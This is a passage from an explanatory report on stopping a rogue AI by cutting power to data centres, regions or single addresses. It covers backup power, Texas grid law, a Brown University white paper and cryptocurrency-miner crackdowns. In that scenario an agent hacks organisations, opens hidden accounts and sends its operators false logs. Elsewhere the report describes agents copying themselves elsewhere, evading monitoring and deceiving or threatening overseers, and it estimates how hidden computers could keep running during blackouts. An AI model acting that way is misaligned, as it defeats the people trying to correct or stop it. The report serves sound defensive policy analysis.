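Vermeer also proposes a specialised AI that would find the rogue AI and remove it from each machine. Gruetzemacher thinks such a tool would be more useful at this stage than for the initial containment. The tool is still hypothetical, and it would need the same networks as the rogue AI to move between machines.

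The authorities might also reconnect the networks too soon. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained rogue AI would probably give no sign of its presence, so the authorities would be tempted to restore everything. The surest remedy would be to leave the networks off and replace the equipment, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

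### Data centres and personal computers

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* is mostly about slower measures, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres, that governments could use to halt AI development in an orderly way. In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues discuss emergencies in which a rogue AI is already running or an attacker is using an AI for a large cyberattack.

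They begin with finding the hardware an AI runs on, which investigators may be able to trace through its internet address. Software that detects AI-written text might also help, as might watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output. They suggest slowing the AI's spread by looking for weaknesses in software before an AI can exploit them, and by running publicity campaigns that ask people not to cooperate with rogue systems. To limit the damage without stopping the AI, they want fail-safe mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure caused by AI in one part does not bring down the rest.

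The gap between data centres and personal computers is clearest in the paper's ratings of how ready each measure is. Barnett and colleagues give restrictions at data centres the highest rating, which means that no technological hurdles remain. Restrictions on consumer computers get the lowest rating, which is for measures without even a working prototype. They call the ratings preliminary, and a measure that is technically ready may still be politically infeasible.

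For an AI that has spread to personal computers, the appendix offers only directions for research: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and developing cyber weapons that could get into very many machines. A grid shutdown or a pulse would also affect every other computer and appliance in the area.

Barnett and colleagues hope that governments can leave consumer computers out of long-term monitoring. This depends on advanced models not having spread and on dangerous uses still needing a lot of computing power. The hope looks less realistic than it did in 2025, because capable open-weight models now run on a single gaming graphics card.

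In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as an open question how far AI can spread before an off switch becomes infeasible. They suggest that an escaped AI may partly resemble a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. They also ask whether responders would have several independent ways to shut down a data centre in case one failed. Such backups would help at that data centre but would not stop copies running elsewhere.

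### Whether stopping the actions is enough

Defenders may not need to stop an AI's computation. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would follow if defenders could reliably stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whenever it tried to do harm. It would then not matter whether the AI had gone rogue or was working for a criminal or a hostile state. Even openly published models would no longer threaten humanity's survival, wherever they were running.

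This argument is persuasive for an agent that acts through institutions. A bank can refuse a suspicious transfer without knowing which model ordered it or where that model runs. Gruetzemacher accepts a limited version of it, since he thinks society could begin to recover while a rogue AI survived in a contained state. He prefers safeguards that rely on physical and mathematical limits, because greater intelligence would not get an AI past them. For example, a power station could have a physical shutdown control that no cyberattack can bypass.

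Blocking actions can work even against someone running a model locally, if their plan needs something hard to get. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might get instructions from a model on their laptop but still be unable to buy the materials. Unlike a network cut, screening affects only people who order DNA.

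But defenders have to recognise a harmful action and have a point at which they can block it. A conversation offers no such point, since a model on a laptop can encourage its owner's delusions or coach the owner in deceiving a relative without sending anything over a network. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, recommend giving an AI only the tools and permissions that its task requires, but warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. The same risk applies to a contained AI if the staff investigating it have to talk to it.

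*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that blocking one essential step reduces the danger only from plans that need that step. Other plans may still work, and an AI that is still computing can keep looking for them, while defenders have to keep every block in place. That is a good reason to stop the computation wherever somebody can find the machines.

If nobody can find the copies, a block has to last as long as they do. A bank can refuse an agent's transfers for years with little effect on its other customers, but a government that shuts down the internet to stop the same agent will have to restore service long before anyone has found the last copy.

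## Cutting the power to a data centre

A data centre is the easiest electrical target for anyone trying to stop an AI. It can't move, it has an owner, and a large one draws so much power that the local utility knows which lines feed it. But disconnecting those lines rarely stops the computers, because most data centres have backup batteries and generators.

### From the power line to the server

A large data centre gets its electricity from the high-voltage transmission network. In Northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, many of the lines run at 230 kilovolts. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and cables carry the electricity to the site's switchgear, a row of cabinets containing large switches and circuit breakers. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries with control electronics,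 and on to the racks of servers.

When the grid voltage strays too far from normal, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over within a fraction of a second. Its batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, and diesel generators start in less than a minute. On-site tanks often hold enough fuel for a day or two, and tanker deliveries can keep the generators running for much longer. Some operators leave the chips they use for training without any backup, so those chips would stop as soon as grid power failed, but the training run could resume later from a saved file.

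| Switch | Who can open it | What the servers run on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers on the transmission line or at the substation | The utility, often by remote control | Batteries for minutes, then generators for a day or more |
| Main switchgear on the site | The data centre's operator | The same batteries and generators |
| Generator controls and fuel valves | The data centre's operator (fuel suppliers can also stop deliveries) | The grid if it is still connected, otherwise batteries for minutes |
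| Switches between the UPS and the servers | The data centre's staff | Nothing |
| A single server's power switch | The data centre's staff, or the server's owner by remote control | Nothing, but neighbouring servers continue |

Only the last two switches stop computation at once, and both are inside the building. Many computer rooms also have an emergency button that cuts all the power in the room, including the power from the batteries. Somebody there has to be willing to press it. In a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their own servers, the button would stop every company's servers in the room.

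Backup equipment sometimes fails. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reported that rapid swings in the power AI chips draw were making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Some sites would therefore shut down sooner than their owners planned, but a government could hardly rely on this happening at the one site it needed to stop.

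### How backup power performed in Virginia

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, an overheated connection failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Protective equipment isolated the fault within about a twentieth of a second. It then tried several times to switch the line back on, as it normally does, but each attempt hit the same fault. Less than half a minute after the line was first disconnected, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts (MW) had switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage on the grid, and about a minute later data centres drawing another 1,099 MW also switched to backup power.

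PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, put the total loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history. Dominion Energy, the local utility, reported in preliminary findings that the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*).

Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW. The American Public Power Association notes that in 2024 the data centres' own controls disconnected them, not the utility's equipment. POWER Magazine explains that these controls count voltage disturbances, typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, and stay there until someone reconnects the site by hand. Some of the data centres stayed off the grid for hours.

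These events are good evidence that backup power can carry thousands of megawatts of computing at short notice. We can learn little from them about how long it would last if a government also blocked fuel deliveries, because the owners could return to the grid whenever they liked.

The July event also gives some idea of how a deliberate cut would affect the grid. When demand suddenly drops, power stations briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises. In July it rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz, and operators restored the balance within nine minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. The data centres in Loudoun County, the larger of the two main clusters, can together draw up to about 4,250 MW. So a utility could probably disconnect any one of them without endangering other customers, especially if it warned the grid operator first.

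### Data centres that generate their own power

Some developers are building power plants next to their data centres, often because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* describes a proposed plant for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that could emit more than 7.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If the plant burns natural gas, those emissions suggest an output of very roughly 2,000 MW.

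A utility cannot cut power to a site that has no grid connection. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, told Utility Dive that such sites would generally fall outside its connection process, although they might still have to register with the state regulator.

Outsiders could then shut the site down by cutting off its fuel. A large gas plant burns too much gas to store more than a little on site, so the pipeline company could stop it by closing a valve, perhaps sooner than a diesel site would run out of fuel. But the operator may also have diesel generators. A site with enough solar panels and batteries would have no supplier that could cut it off, so only somebody on the site could turn off the power.

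### The Brown University white paper

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of this kind of shutdown. In it, political scientists Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court. They call cutting a data centre off from the grid a weak backstop at best.

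They place the power cut at the top of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
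| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
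| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The first two failures have some basis in observed behaviour. Colgan and colleagues say there are signs from tests that AI agents may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used accounts their operators did not know about.

They see four reasons why the lower rungs might all fail. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might be unable to. The AI might have compromised the systems for monitoring it and shutting it down. Or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. These are unlikely to all happen by chance, but a capable AI could cause them deliberately by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

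To show when a power cut would be useful, Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that investigators can identify. They avoid a threat to civilisation because governments might then ignore legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a leading closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space in a colocation data centre. The model's original developer cannot switch the agent off because it controls neither the agent nor the servers.

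Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new accounts under the company's verified billing arrangement until nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It starts taking money disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The company notices nothing because the agent sends it false logs.

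The scenario is plausible, partly because the agent doesn't need to be especially intelligent. It is also a fairly easy case for the authorities, since the agent occupies one rented space in one building. Even so, Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include trouble finding the machines, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power, which they say kept data centres running in two recent events after the grid connection was lost. Somebody would have to establish which authority could give the order and which company had to obey it while the agent was still hacking hospitals.

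Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The Virginia events support this criticism, because a lawful order to the utility would have achieved little by itself at sites whose generators were ready to take over.

Their analysis applies only to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

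This condition is hard to meet. Copying the 1,400 GB of Kimi K3.1 Pro over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data centre, would take about 19 minutes. An agent built on an open-weight model might not need to copy the weights. It could send its instructions, saved notes and passwords, perhaps a few megabytes, to a rented server that already had the same model installed. An agent built on closed weights, as in the white paper's scenario, would have to steal the weights first.

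### What Texas law requires of large data centres

Texas has gone further than most places in preparing to disconnect data centres, though to protect households from blackouts rather than for AI safety. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the grid ran short of electricity and millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that a 2025 state law, SB 6, could prevent a repeat.

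The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* directs the Public Utility Commission, the state regulator, to set connection standards for sites that would draw more than 75 MW, about as much as 60,000 American homes use on average. The commission may choose a lower threshold. A separate provision requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting off customers that connect directly to the transmission network, and to install any equipment this requires before the connection goes live. This provision sets no minimum size, although news reports usually apply the 75 MW threshold to it too.

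The shut-off requirement covers only customers that connected after 31 December 2025, and it exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. Utilities may use the equipment during "firm load shed", the last stage of a shortage, when the grid operator orders them to disconnect customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted power.

Before that stage, ERCOT has a milder option for large sites whose backup generators can cover at least half of their demand. Once it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility tell these sites to start their generators or reduce their consumption. SB 6 also creates a voluntary programme that pays sites of at least 75 MW to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

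The commission had put several parts of the law into practice by late 2026. In April the Texas Secretary of State published the commission's rule for large customers that want to share a site with an existing power plant. One of the first big tests was a 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm. The developer, Crusoe, argued that taking the entire site offline in an emergency was disproportionate. In July the commission still required the data centre to be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes, with a physical breaker if necessary, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning when practicable, and the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes.

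The wider connection standards followed on 18 September. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power. In August, Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a pause on new data centre connections while the state audited a queue of requests for 474,000 MW. Because the shut-off requirement applies only to customers connected since January 2026, few data centres can have the equipment yet.

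### Using grid equipment in an AI emergency

The Texas equipment would help someone trying to stop an AI. A utility that had installed and tested it would know which breaker to open and whom to call at the data centre, which could save hours in an emergency.

But stopping an AI requires cutting power to the servers themselves, whereas in a shortage ERCOT only needs the data centre to stop drawing power from the grid. A site can do that by switching to its diesel generators, which keep the servers running. SB 6 explicitly gives large sites with enough backup this option.

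Strict rules for grid emergencies may make an AI harder to stop. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, said after the Crusoe decision that building a data centre beside a power plant in this way now essentially requires full backup capacity, although he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, a rule that makes it easier to disconnect data centres from the grid will also encourage their owners to buy enough generators to run without the grid.

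An hour's warning gives a company time to move its customers' work to another site, but it would also give a rogue agent on the servers time to copy itself elsewhere, if the warning arrived by email or in a system the agent could read. Even the 30 minutes allowed for the shutdown is longer than the 19 minutes needed to copy Kimi K3.1 Pro over a fairly ordinary connection. In an AI emergency, staff would have to cut the network first, or shut everything down without notice.

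These provisions are also written for shortages. They do not authorise a utility to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing, and a utility that did so might have to defend itself in court.

Adapting the equipment would not be technically difficult. A breaker between the UPS and the servers, or a control that disconnected the grid and blocked the generators and batteries at the same time, would stop the computers at once. The designers would need to keep the control off any network an AI could reach. They would also have to protect it from saboteurs and accidents, because a false alarm would crash every server in the building.

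### Grid connection as a safety measure

The case for using electricity to make AI safer rests on large data centres being much harder to move than models, which can be copied in minutes, or chips, which can be smuggled across a border. A site that needs hundreds of megawatts also needs land, transformers, a substation and usually years of negotiation with a utility that can refuse to supply it. During that negotiation, governments could require information about who owns the site and what it will run, and proof that a shutdown works even when the backup generators are running.

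Some precedents exist for imposing such conditions on computing sites but not on ordinary customers. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that Texas might deny grid access to projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on local communities. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, requires cryptocurrency miners to cut nearly all of their demand at short notice for up to 300 hours a year.

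Federal reliability rules may soon give officials a list of whom to call at large computing sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the grid, has drafted rules that would require the owners and operators of these sites to register. Wharton's presentation gives the proposed threshold as 50 MW at a connection of at least 100 kilovolts. NERC wants the register to prevent events like the one in July, but officials who had traced an AI to a large site could also use it to reach the people running the site. The register would not show which models were running there.

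*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes a way to cut the power without an order, so nobody would have to prove that an AI was dangerous or find an open court. Simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, would be installed on the power supplies of all data centres, internet providers and major network hubs. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, the breakers would cut the power unless a person at each site had intervened during the previous three hours.

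This would help if an AI had incapacitated its operators or locked them out. It would do little in the Brown scenario, where the staff believe everything is normal and would renew the power every week. Breakers on the incoming supply would leave the batteries and generators working, so the breakers would have to be installed closer to the servers. A forgotten renewal at an internet provider could take thousands of customers offline. Requiring new AI data centres to install a manual shut-off that overrides their backup power would be cheaper and much less dangerous.

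Such requirements would work slowly because they apply mainly to new connections, and developers could avoid some of them by generating their own power or building abroad. Utilities also have no expertise in judging AI models, so some other body would have to decide which sites were dangerous. These are reasons not to rely on grid connection alone, but they are weaker objections to making sure that the largest sites, most of which will still want the grid, have a working shut-off.

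### Small sites and hosted models

Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less hardware than training it, so the sites able to run a dangerous AI are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to produce one. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough fast memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits per weight and draws about 14 kilowatts, slightly more than a home charger for an electric car. A 75 MW data centre could hold about 4,000 such servers, allowing for cooling.

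Running many agents does not require a large site either. A dozen H100 chips could serve about 1,000 agents at once at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for a smaller model. Those chips would fit in two ordinary servers, which would draw far less power than the thresholds in Texas or in NERC's draft rules.

Cutting the power to one data centre, even a very large one, might slow a model's service down without stopping it. Companies that host popular models usually run them at several sites, and software automatically sends requests to the others when one fails. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about very capable AI systems, which run across many computers and so cannot be shut down by pulling a single plug.

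A power cut works best against a training run or an agent confined to one known building, provided that someone inside can disconnect the backup supply. A rack in a university basement or a small company's office shares a meter with everything else in the building, so a utility could stop it from outside only by cutting power to the whole building.

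## Cutting the power to a region or to single addresses

Utilities routinely disconnect homes and small offices, either by neighbourhood or by individual meter. Most homes have no backup supply, so utilities rarely need help from anyone inside, as they would at a data centre. Knowing which homes to disconnect is harder.

### Feeders and rotating cuts

Electricity reaches a neighbourhood from a substation through a line called a feeder, which typically serves a few hundred to a few thousand customers. An operator in a control room can usually disconnect the whole feeder within seconds by opening a circuit breaker. During a shortage, operators cut power to one group of feeders for an hour or more, then restore it as they cut off the next group. This is called rotating load shedding.

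South Africa has more experience with planned power cuts than almost any other country. Its state utility, Eskom, measures shortages in stages of about 1,000 MW, and customers lose power for two to four hours at a time on a published timetable. Eskom made these cuts on more than 300 days in 2023. Such cuts would barely disrupt someone running a local model, who could use a laptop's battery for part of the gap and restart a desktop afterwards. Repeated cuts also become less effective as people adapt. Eskom's estimate of the country's rooftop solar capacity rose from 983 MW in March 2022 to 4,412 MW in June 2023, and many buyers added batteries.

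Stopping a computer for longer means leaving its feeder off. Utilities in Texas did this unintentionally during the winter storm of February 2021, when the grid operator ordered them to disconnect up to 20,000 MW and didn't fully lift the order for almost three days. They had planned to rotate the cuts, but after exempting feeders that served hospitals and other critical customers, they had too few left to rotate. Some homes lost power for days while others never lost it. A computer in a flat next to a hospital would probably have kept running.

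### Remotely switched meters

A smart meter records a building's electricity use and reports it to the utility. Many also have a switch that lets the utility cut the power remotely, usually because a customer has moved out or stopped paying. American utilities had installed about 119 million smart meters by 2022, about 72 percent of all their meters. The meter for a larger building often lacks this switch, so the utility would have to send a crew to disconnect the building.

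Given a list of addresses, a utility with these switches could probably disconnect thousands of scattered homes in a day without cutting off their neighbours. No other way of cutting the power is as precise. Disconnection would work best on hijacked computers whose owners don't want to help the AI, although phoning those owners and asking them to turn the machines off might be simpler. It would work less well against people who want to keep a model running, because they can take a laptop to another address.

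Some meters can also limit a customer's power without cutting it off. When an Italian household doesn't pay its electricity bill, the network company first reduces the household's supply to 15 percent of the contracted power for about two weeks. On the common 3-kilowatt contract, that leaves 450 watts. A gaming computer drawing 350 watts would still run if the owner turned off nearly everything else.

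Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2010 that putting a remote off switch in every home's electricity meter would give an attacker a way to black out a country. A rogue AI with strong hacking skills might use these switches before the defenders did.

### Three deliberate regional cut-offs

In dry, windy weather, the Californian utility PG&E turns off lines that could start wildfires. In late October 2019 it cut power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses in northern and central California, many of them for two days or longer. On 28 October federal regulators counted 874 mobile phone sites out of service. Marin County, just north of San Francisco, had lost 57 percent of its sites, but most of the region still had a signal.

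Other cuts have lasted far longer. In October 2023 Israel stopped supplying Gaza with about 120 MW of electricity, and the territory's only power station ran out of fuel on 11 October. More than two million people lost mains electricity. Israel reconnected one line, to a desalination plant, in November 2024 and cut it again in March 2025. Hospitals and water plants ran on generators when they could get fuel, and residents charged their phones from solar panels.

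The nearest precedent for cutting power, networks and payments together is in Tigray, a region of about six million people in northern Ethiopia. It lost its electricity, phones, internet and banking when civil war broke out in November 2020. Some services returned for part of 2021, but the regional capital, Mekelle, did not rejoin the national grid until December 2022. Even hospitals could not rely on their generators, because fuel was short. UN investigators held the federal government and its allies responsible for withholding the services.

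Nobody seems to have measured how many computers kept working in any of these places, but Gaza's experience suggests that small devices are the last to stop. A phone running a small model draws about 5 watts, so a solar panel that can charge a family's phones could also keep that phone running.

### How the Iberian blackout brought down the networks

A power cut also disconnects people from the internet, but not all at once. The best measurements come from 28 April 2025, when an accidental grid failure cut electricity across Spain and Portugal for about ten hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025).

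Home internet connections failed first, because a router without a battery stops working when the mains power fails. People then turned to mobile networks, whose base stations had backup power. *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, an account by researchers at the Portuguese institute INESC TEC, reports that the batteries in Portugal's base stations last two to eight hours and that the most critical stations have diesel generators.

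*How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) tracked mobile service in Spain during the blackout, using data from the network-testing company Ookla. The data came from phones that regularly check in the background whether they can find a signal. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) applied the same method to Portugal.

| Time after the power failed | Spain | Portugal |
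|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | Under 0.5% of users without any mobile service | Under 0.1% |
| 30 minutes | Well above normal, as sites with little or no backup fail | Small city sites already gone |
| 2 hours | About 12% on the worst-affected operator | Over 10% of all users |
| 4 hours | Losses slow down, then rise sharply as larger batteries run out | Over 90% on DIGI, the newest operator |
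| 8 to 10 hours | Over half of users in many regions | More than a third of all users, and almost 70% on Vodafone |
| The next day | Over half still without service in parts of Andalusia at 6 am | DIGI still down after 24 hours |

Spain's peak figure is for the worst-hit regions. Judging by Kehoe's comparison with Portugal, the worst-hit Spanish operator seems to have had around a third of its users nationwide without service at the peak. Backup power made a large difference. MEO, a Portuguese operator with batteries at many of its sites, never had more than about 16 percent of its users without service. Operators also made their batteries last longer by turning off 5G and reducing transmission power.

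A phone needs more than a working mast to connect. Science Media Centre Spain explains that a message also passes through routers and other equipment further along, all of which need power. A failure of such equipment may explain DIGI's long outage, since Kehoe suspects that equipment at the core of its network in Lisbon had stopped. Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos* reports that internet traffic fell by about 90 percent in Portugal and 80 percent in Spain. Those falls are much larger than the share of phones that lost signal, presumably because so much traffic normally goes through home and office connections.

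An AI agent on a home computer would therefore lose its usual connection immediately but might get a few more hours through a phone. A regional power cut also cuts network access, but slowly and unevenly. Anyone ordering one to isolate an AI would have to expect that for several hours it could still send messages or copy itself to another country.

The damage can cross borders too. Morocco kept its electricity throughout, but some of its operators reached the rest of the world through Spain, and popular websites took over 20 percent longer to load in Morocco. People dealing with an emergency would have the same difficulties as everyone else. Portugal's telecoms regulator found that calls to the emergency number were severely restricted on fixed networks, although they still got through wherever at least one mobile network was working, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning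 in future blackouts* (2025).

### How governments found cryptocurrency miners

Cutting off single addresses would avoid most of this harm, but the authorities would have to find the computers. The nearest precedent is the search for cryptocurrency miners. Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by running specialised computers that repeat a calculation. Mining uses a great deal of electricity, and several governments have tried to stop it, usually to protect the grid.

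China made the largest attempt to cut power to bitcoin miners. In June 2021 the province of Sichuan told its power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected bitcoin mining sites, and other provinces took similar steps. The computation going into bitcoin worldwide fell by about half within two months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of it dropped from 44 percent in May to zero in July.

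Neither fall lasted. Miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and the worldwide total had recovered by the end of the year. China's estimated share was back up to 22 percent in September 2021. The Cambridge centre estimates locations from internet addresses, and some miners had probably kept running in China while hiding theirs for a time. Another tracker put China's share at about 14 percent in October 2025, four years after the ban.

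Kazakhstan's electricity demand rose by about 8 percent in 2021, several times its normal growth, as cryptocurrency miners arrived from China. The national grid company cut off mining sites in January 2022. Officials then targeted unregistered sites and in February reported closing 13 that together drew 202 MW, an average of more than 15 MW each. A site that size is about as easy to notice in a power company's records as a factory. By mid-March, officials had shut 106 sites.

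Kuwait found much smaller operations. In April 2025 the authorities searched the Wafrah area, where they believed about 100 homes contained mining machines. Some were using up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. The electricity ministry said consumption in the area fell by 55 percent after the raids. This is the most encouraging case for finding computers in houses, but the district was thinly populated and the homes' electricity use was very conspicuous.

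Iran has searched for illegal cryptocurrency-mining machines for years and still has no reliable count of them. In 2024 it offered the public a reward for each one they reported. An electricity official in Tehran said in August 2025 that the country had about 427,000 active machines, 95 percent of them unlicensed, drawing over 1,400 MW. A few weeks earlier, the state power company had said that more than 900,000 illegal machines stopped during an internet shutdown in June, reducing demand by 2,400 MW. Both claims work out to a realistic 3 kilowatts or so per machine, but the second count is about twice the first. Iranian officials have a motive to blame miners for the country's power shortages. The June shutdown also came during a war, when many businesses had closed for other reasons, which would also have reduced demand.

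Cryptocurrency miners are vulnerable to a network cut because they must keep reporting their results to be paid. Their traffic can also reveal them. In 2021 the Chinese province of Jiangsu found 4,502 internet addresses connecting to mining services, about a fifth of which belonged to public bodies, universities and companies. It estimated that they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address. Many probably used too little power for the power company to notice. A local model that answers its owner's questions sends no such traffic.

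Heat is another clue. Malaysia's national utility flies drones with thermal cameras over suspected premises. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that looked from the air like a cannabis farm because it was hot and had unusual wiring. They found about 100 bitcoin machines. Even an accurate measurement of heat or electricity use doesn't show investigators what equipment is responsible.

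### Why home AI is harder to find

A modern cryptocurrency mining machine draws about 3.3 kilowatts day and night, or 79 kilowatt-hours a day. That is almost three times the consumption of an average American home, so a miner with ten machines in the garage uses as much electricity as almost 30 homes. A gaming computer that runs a model for four hours a day at 350 watts uses 1.4 kilowatt-hours, less than a fan heater uses in an hour at full power.

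The load is also irregular. When a chatbot's owner types a question, the graphics card draws a few hundred watts for perhaps half a minute, then goes idle while the owner reads. Most smart meters record one total for every 15 or 30 minutes, which combines these bursts with the electricity used by appliances such as the kettle and the fridge. A more detailed record would show the bursts but could not reliably distinguish AI from a computer game, because both use the graphics card.

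An agent that ran all day and night would be more visible, because its constant 350 watts, or 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day, would more than double the electricity use of a typical British home. But an electric car driven 40 kilometres a day needs about as much, and an electric heater can need more. A rogue AI on hijacked computers could also use each machine for only an hour or two, which would add less to the consumption at each address.

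Even an unrealistically good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a city has a million homes and 1,000 of them contain a copy of a rogue AI. If the detector finds 90 percent of the copies and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other homes, it will produce a list of about 10,890 addresses:

true alarms = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

About 92 percent of the homes on the list would not be running a copy, so a utility that disconnected all of them would cut off about eleven uninvolved households for each copy it stopped. Investigators could use the list to decide where to look next, but they would need other evidence, such as network traffic, before cutting anyone's power.

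Larger equipment is a more promising target. The server with eight B300 chips that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as four mining machines. If it ran constantly in a house, it would use 336 kilowatt-hours a day, and a utility looking for miners would probably find it. It would be much less conspicuous in an office block or a workshop. Four Mac Studios running the same model slowly would draw about 1,200 watts, which their owner could pass off as the electricity use of an ordinary heater.

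Electricity records could therefore help to find undeclared concentrations of AI computing. They are nearly useless for finding a person with a gaming computer, and the Chinese and Iranian experience suggests that even much larger loads are hard to eliminate permanently.

### A 72-hour regional blackout

If the authorities cannot find the computers, they could still cut off a whole region. Three days is a useful length to consider because the European Commission recommends that households keep enough emergency supplies for 72 hours, as Euronews (2026) reports. The calculation is simple:

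hours of inference = stored energy in watt-hours ÷ power in watts

The table assumes that batteries start full and computers run continuously. The home battery holds 13.5 kilowatt-hours, a common size. In the house with solar panels and in one of the battery examples, a fridge, a few lights and other small appliances use another 150 watts on average.

| Set-up | Energy available over three days | Power used | Hours of inference out of 72 |
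|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with no battery | None | 350 W | 0 |
| Laptop | 0.1 kWh | 60 W | 1.7 |
| Desktop with a home battery, nothing else on | 13.5 kWh | 350 W | 39 |
| The same, with fridge and lights on | 13.5 kWh | 500 W | 27 |
| House with battery and 5 kW of solar panels, sunny weather | 13.5 kWh, plus 25 kWh a day | 500 W | 72 |
| The same house in a dark northern winter | 13.5 kWh, plus 3 kWh a day | 500 W | 45 |
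| Server room with a diesel generator and 500 litres of fuel | About 1,500 kWh | 20 kW | 72 |

The desktop without a battery is surely the most common of these, so a blackout would stop most home computers at once. The laptop's owner could stretch its 100 minutes of battery life by turning it off between questions. That would allow about 60,000 tokens a day, or 60 long answers, which is enough for someone who wants advice but far too little for a busy agent.

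With nothing else on, the desktop could produce up to 10 million tokens in its 39 hours, at the theoretical speed of 74 tokens per second. Some electric cars have an ordinary socket, and a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would run the desktop for about 170 hours.

Most home solar systems turn themselves off when the grid fails, so that they don't electrify lines that repair crews believe are dead. The house in the table can use its panels during an outage only if it has equipment that separates it from the grid and lets the panels recharge the battery.

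The server room contains one of the 14-kilowatt servers and its cooling equipment. A generator burns roughly a third of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so powering the room for the three days would take about 475 litres. An owner with 200 litres could run it for 30 hours. Owners who could buy more fuel would have no fixed time limit, so a blackout meant to stop them would also require halting fuel sales.

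These figures cover computation but not internet access. If the networks failed as they did in Spain, the laptop might have a phone connection for most of its 100 minutes, but the desktop would probably be offline for most of its 39 hours. The server room might keep its connection for longer if its fibre line led to equipment with generators. Anyone with a satellite terminal could stay online for as long as the backup power lasted.

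### Iran's threat to cut electricity instead

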